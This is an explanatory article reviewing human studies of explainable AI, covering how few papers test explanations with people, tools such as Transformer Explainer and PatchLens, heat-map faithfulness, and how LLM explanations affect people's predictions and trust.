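Only a test with people could show whether users would mistake a similar article for the source of an answer, and researchers run few such tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of academic papers. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a study with people.

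### Counting the tests

The real share is probably higher, because the search was narrow. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts for "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They checked the resulting 253 papers by hand, discarded 16 as off topic and found no test with people in another 109. But their search terms did not include "study" or "participants", so they could have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 200 participants".

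Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. Other reviews suggest a large undercount. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 11% of the conference papers they reviewed included a study with users, and an earlier review of 300 papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five did. These reviews covered different sets of papers, so there is no single correct percentage, but tests with people are the exception in all of them.

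Many of the tests are also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to test explanations meant for people such as doctors or pilots, and some relied on two or three experts. Many just asked people whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an explanation that had grammatical errors or faulty logic.

Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults. Most of the studies they examined were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations and tested methods with users and in settings that had little in common with the intended ones. Most also lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation. A baseline shows how well people do without an explanation. A placebo looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful, like the empty explanations of Social Security that people found as satisfying as the real ones. Without either, researchers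 can't tell whether people improved because of what the explanation contained or because they had practised.

### Five things to measure

Studies that report that an explanation "helped" can be measuring quite different things. For example, researchers testing an explanation of the hiring model on recruiters could measure any of the following.

| Measure | What a recruiter would do |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how good the explanation seems |
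| Trust | Say how far they would rely on the model |
| Knowledge | Answer questions about how the model works |
| Prediction | Say whether the model will invite the next applicant |
| Appropriate reliance | Accept the model's good recommendations and reject its bad ones |

Satisfaction and trust are opinions, so they are easy to collect. But they can rise even when people have learned nothing, as when jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. Knowledge, prediction and reliance can be marked right or wrong, but a person could do well on one and badly on another. A recruiter might know that the model gives most weight to experience and still not notice when it has misread a CV.

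### Teaching people how language models work

Transformer Explainer is a web page that runs GPT-2 in the user's browser and animates the steps from a prompt to the next token. Users can type their own text and adjust how random the choice of token is. Cho and colleagues, in *Transformer Explainer* (2024), tested it with 90 people who said they knew little about generative AI. A third used the tool, a third read a well-known blog post, and a third watched a video series with more than 7.5 million views. Everyone then took the same seven-question quiz without looking back at the material.

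People who had used the tool got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better than the people who had read the blog post. One viewer rated their own understanding 4 out of 5, then said on reaching the quiz, "I didn't really remember the details."

The result applies to people who are willing to make an effort, since Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for signs that they had not engaged with the material. Participants took the quiz straight after the lesson, so it did not measure how much they would remember a month later. The seven questions covered the design that such models share, for example why attention has several parallel parts, so someone could answer them all correctly without knowing why a model gave a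 particular answer.

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) had less success with language models in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They assigned 605 people to one of four topics: fairness, diversity, the assumptions built into datasets, or language models. Some people used an interactive article from Google, some read the same material as a PDF, and some had no lesson. Before and after, participants had to identify the main problem in realistic cases, such as a company using AI to screen CVs, and choose a suitable remedy.

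On the topic of datasets, the average score of people who used the interactive article rose from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The average for people who had no lesson also rose, from 0.46 to 0.58. Across all the topics, Zhao and colleagues found no reliable difference between the interactive article, the PDF and no lesson after adjusting for people's starting scores.

People's performance on the topic of language models declined in all three groups. Yet those who used the interactive article on the topic raised their rating of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, and those who read the PDF raised theirs by 0.15.

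Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive. This could explain why the lessons didn't help, but not why people who had no lesson also did worse. The questions after the lesson were different from those before it, so they may have been harder. In that case, the decline is weak evidence that language models are difficult to teach. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because the lessons made people feel more competent with no sign that they had become so.

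### PatchLens: a test of mechanistic tools

Neither of these studies let people change a model's activations. Lincroft and colleagues wanted to know whether people without training could use mechanistic interpretability methods themselves, starting with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students. The students used the logit lens to see which words scored highest at a model's earlier layers. Nine of the ten who finished found behaviour that looked interesting.

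One student gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This could be a trace of a gender stereotype, but it was one result from one prompt, and the student was unsure "how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Students could ask good questions and run the method, but they struggled to design an experiment that would give a general answer.

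Most of the students said they understood more about how models produce text. Some, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain it. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this drop as a more realistic view of their own knowledge, because these students were making competent observations. Researchers using a satisfaction survey might have counted the drop as a failure.

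Several students also wanted to intervene in the model instead of only observing it, so PatchLens, the browser tool that followed, combines the logit lens with activation patching. For the main test, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, then asked everyone 13 multiple-choice questions. One question was about what a chatbot produces when a user asks why it gave an answer. The correct choice was newly generated text, which may sound plausible but is not a record of the model's internal steps.

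| Result | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental effort out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Mentioned trouble with the controls | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

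Scores were 1.22 questions higher with Transformer Explainer than with PatchLens, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions higher to 0.34 lower. Because the interval includes zero, the difference could be due to chance. But the study was large enough to reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so it may have missed a real advantage for Transformer Explainer. A PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question is unlikely.

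The study also can't show how much people learned from either tool, because nobody took the quiz beforehand and there was no group without a tool. Both groups did much better than the average of 3.25 correct answers expected from random guessing, but they may have known some of the answers already, as most of them used generative AI several times a week.

Lincroft and colleagues think the inconclusive result is evidence about the quiz as much as the tools. PatchLens teaches very few technical terms, and people who had learned an idea by watching it happen might not recognise it in a question that used the field's vocabulary. For example, three of the four answers to one question, including the correct one, mentioned the model's "weights", a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. This is a reasonable complaint about that question, but excluding the question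 only reduces the difference from 1.22 to 0.91, so most of the gap has some other cause.

A bigger limitation is that none of the 13 quiz questions was about patching. The quiz covered only general facts about language models and chatbots, to be fair to both groups, so it did not test whether people understood what a successful patch shows or wrongly concluded that the model stores a fact in one place. One participant spent a long time on patching and reported, "I don't think I got it to work."

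PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that learners try their own. Transformer Explainer also accepts any text, but it opens with an example, and nearly all the prompts its users ran added words to that example. PatchLens users mostly kept the form of a question from the tutorial and changed its topic. The tutorial used the prompt "My favorite color is" to show that a model has only the information in the prompt, and one person tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet.

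This is encouraging, because people outside the field will have questions that no tutorial covers. But when Zhao and colleagues counted what people did in the interactive articles, most of the counts had little or no relation to how much people's scores improved.

Transformer Explainer's users complained more often about terminology, while PatchLens users complained more often about the controls. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the subject itself may not be the main barrier for non-experts. This is still a hypothesis, because the comments were short and the two people who sorted them into categories often disagreed at first. PatchLens was also still hard to use, scoring 59.1 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, below the usual benchmark of 68.

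### Predicting what an AI will do

People who understand a system should be able to predict at least some of its behaviour. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and an imaginary AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. The researchers had added a peak or a valley to one part of each line, and this alone determined its class. A heat map highlighted that part.

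Nobody knows for certain what a correct heat map would look like for a real model, but the researchers knew for this test, so they could make the map less faithful by a chosen amount. They shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would get half of them right.

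| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly | People who said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

People did better with more faithful maps, though the small difference between the 100% and 85% maps could be accidental. With the two least faithful maps, they did little better than chance. Over a third of the people with the worst maps still said they understood how the AI worked. Someone using a real heat map would similarly be unable to tell how faithful it was, even if they felt they understood the AI.

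Many people struggled even with a perfectly faithful map. Of the 51 who had one, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the rest scored close to chance. The map showed them where to look, but they had to work out the rule themselves. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used. One answer was that it "focused on the hot areas".

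People who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly either. Of the 23 who predicted well with a perfect map, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Perhaps the other 11 had learned to recognise the right shapes but could not put them into words. All 23 would have passed if the study had measured only prediction, but only 12 if it had asked only for a description.

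Other research has found that people read too much into heat maps. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Schuff and colleagues in which people assumed that highlighted text had caused a decision, even when the model did not rely on it. Training may not prevent such mistakes. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which they also cite, machine-learning practitioners trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and used it for purposes the tools did not support.

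In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations in plain sentences help people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They showed 28 volunteers a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question that changed some detail, such as "all birds" to "some birds". The volunteers predicted the answer to the follow-up, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

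The explanations had a clearer effect on people's confidence than on their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people to predict the model. That is a generous reading of such a small gain, especially as people always saw the explanation on their second attempt.

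The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a convincing but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

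Some recent studies use language models as the predictors instead of people. Karvonen and colleagues showed five models the explanations that other models gave for their own odd behaviour. Ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared ways of explaining answers based on a given text. Among explanations based on input scores, those that identified the most influential sentence improved predictions most. Rewriting explanations in more fluent English did not necessarily help.

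People may not respond to explanations the way language models do. When Hong and Roth gave the task to language models, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

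### Knowing when not to rely on an answer

For most users, noticing when an AI system is wrong matters more than being able to predict it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people trusted wrong answers more when they saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, than when they saw no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning were good at recognising correct answers but poor at catching incorrect ones.

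The same study found that the reasoning produced one of the highest rates of appropriate trust, which seems to contradict this. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a model gets 80 answers right out of 100. One user accepts everything, so she makes the right choice 80 times but catches none of the 20 mistakes. Another accepts 65 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. She also makes the right choice 80 times but catches three quarters of the mistakes. Both users get the same overall score, although the difference between them matters a great deal if the user is a doctor or a judge. The improvement in the TxGNN evaluation was also hard to interpret because an overall score doesn't show this difference.

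*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberate errors in a model's written reasoning. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. Trust depended most on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion.

The hiring model's explanation had this kind of error, because it mentioned the applicant's experience but left out her postcode. A recruiter who already thought three years' experience was too little would agree with the rejection and have little reason to wonder whether anything was missing.

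Wrong explanations can also make people worse at their own work. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations reduced their accuracy, especially among non-experts. In a similar study by Spitzer and colleagues on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked without the AI. But Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to rely on an AI when they shouldn't.

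Teaching people how a language model works does not reliably help them judge its answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), who gave people a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The lesson did not reduce how often they followed its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of its correct ones. Two other studies cited there had better results. Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop improved students' judgement of a model's answers, and Vu and colleagues (2026) found that training students to be wary led them to check answers more often. Both focused on questioning and checking what a model writes, which may be easier to apply than knowledge of how it predicts the next token.
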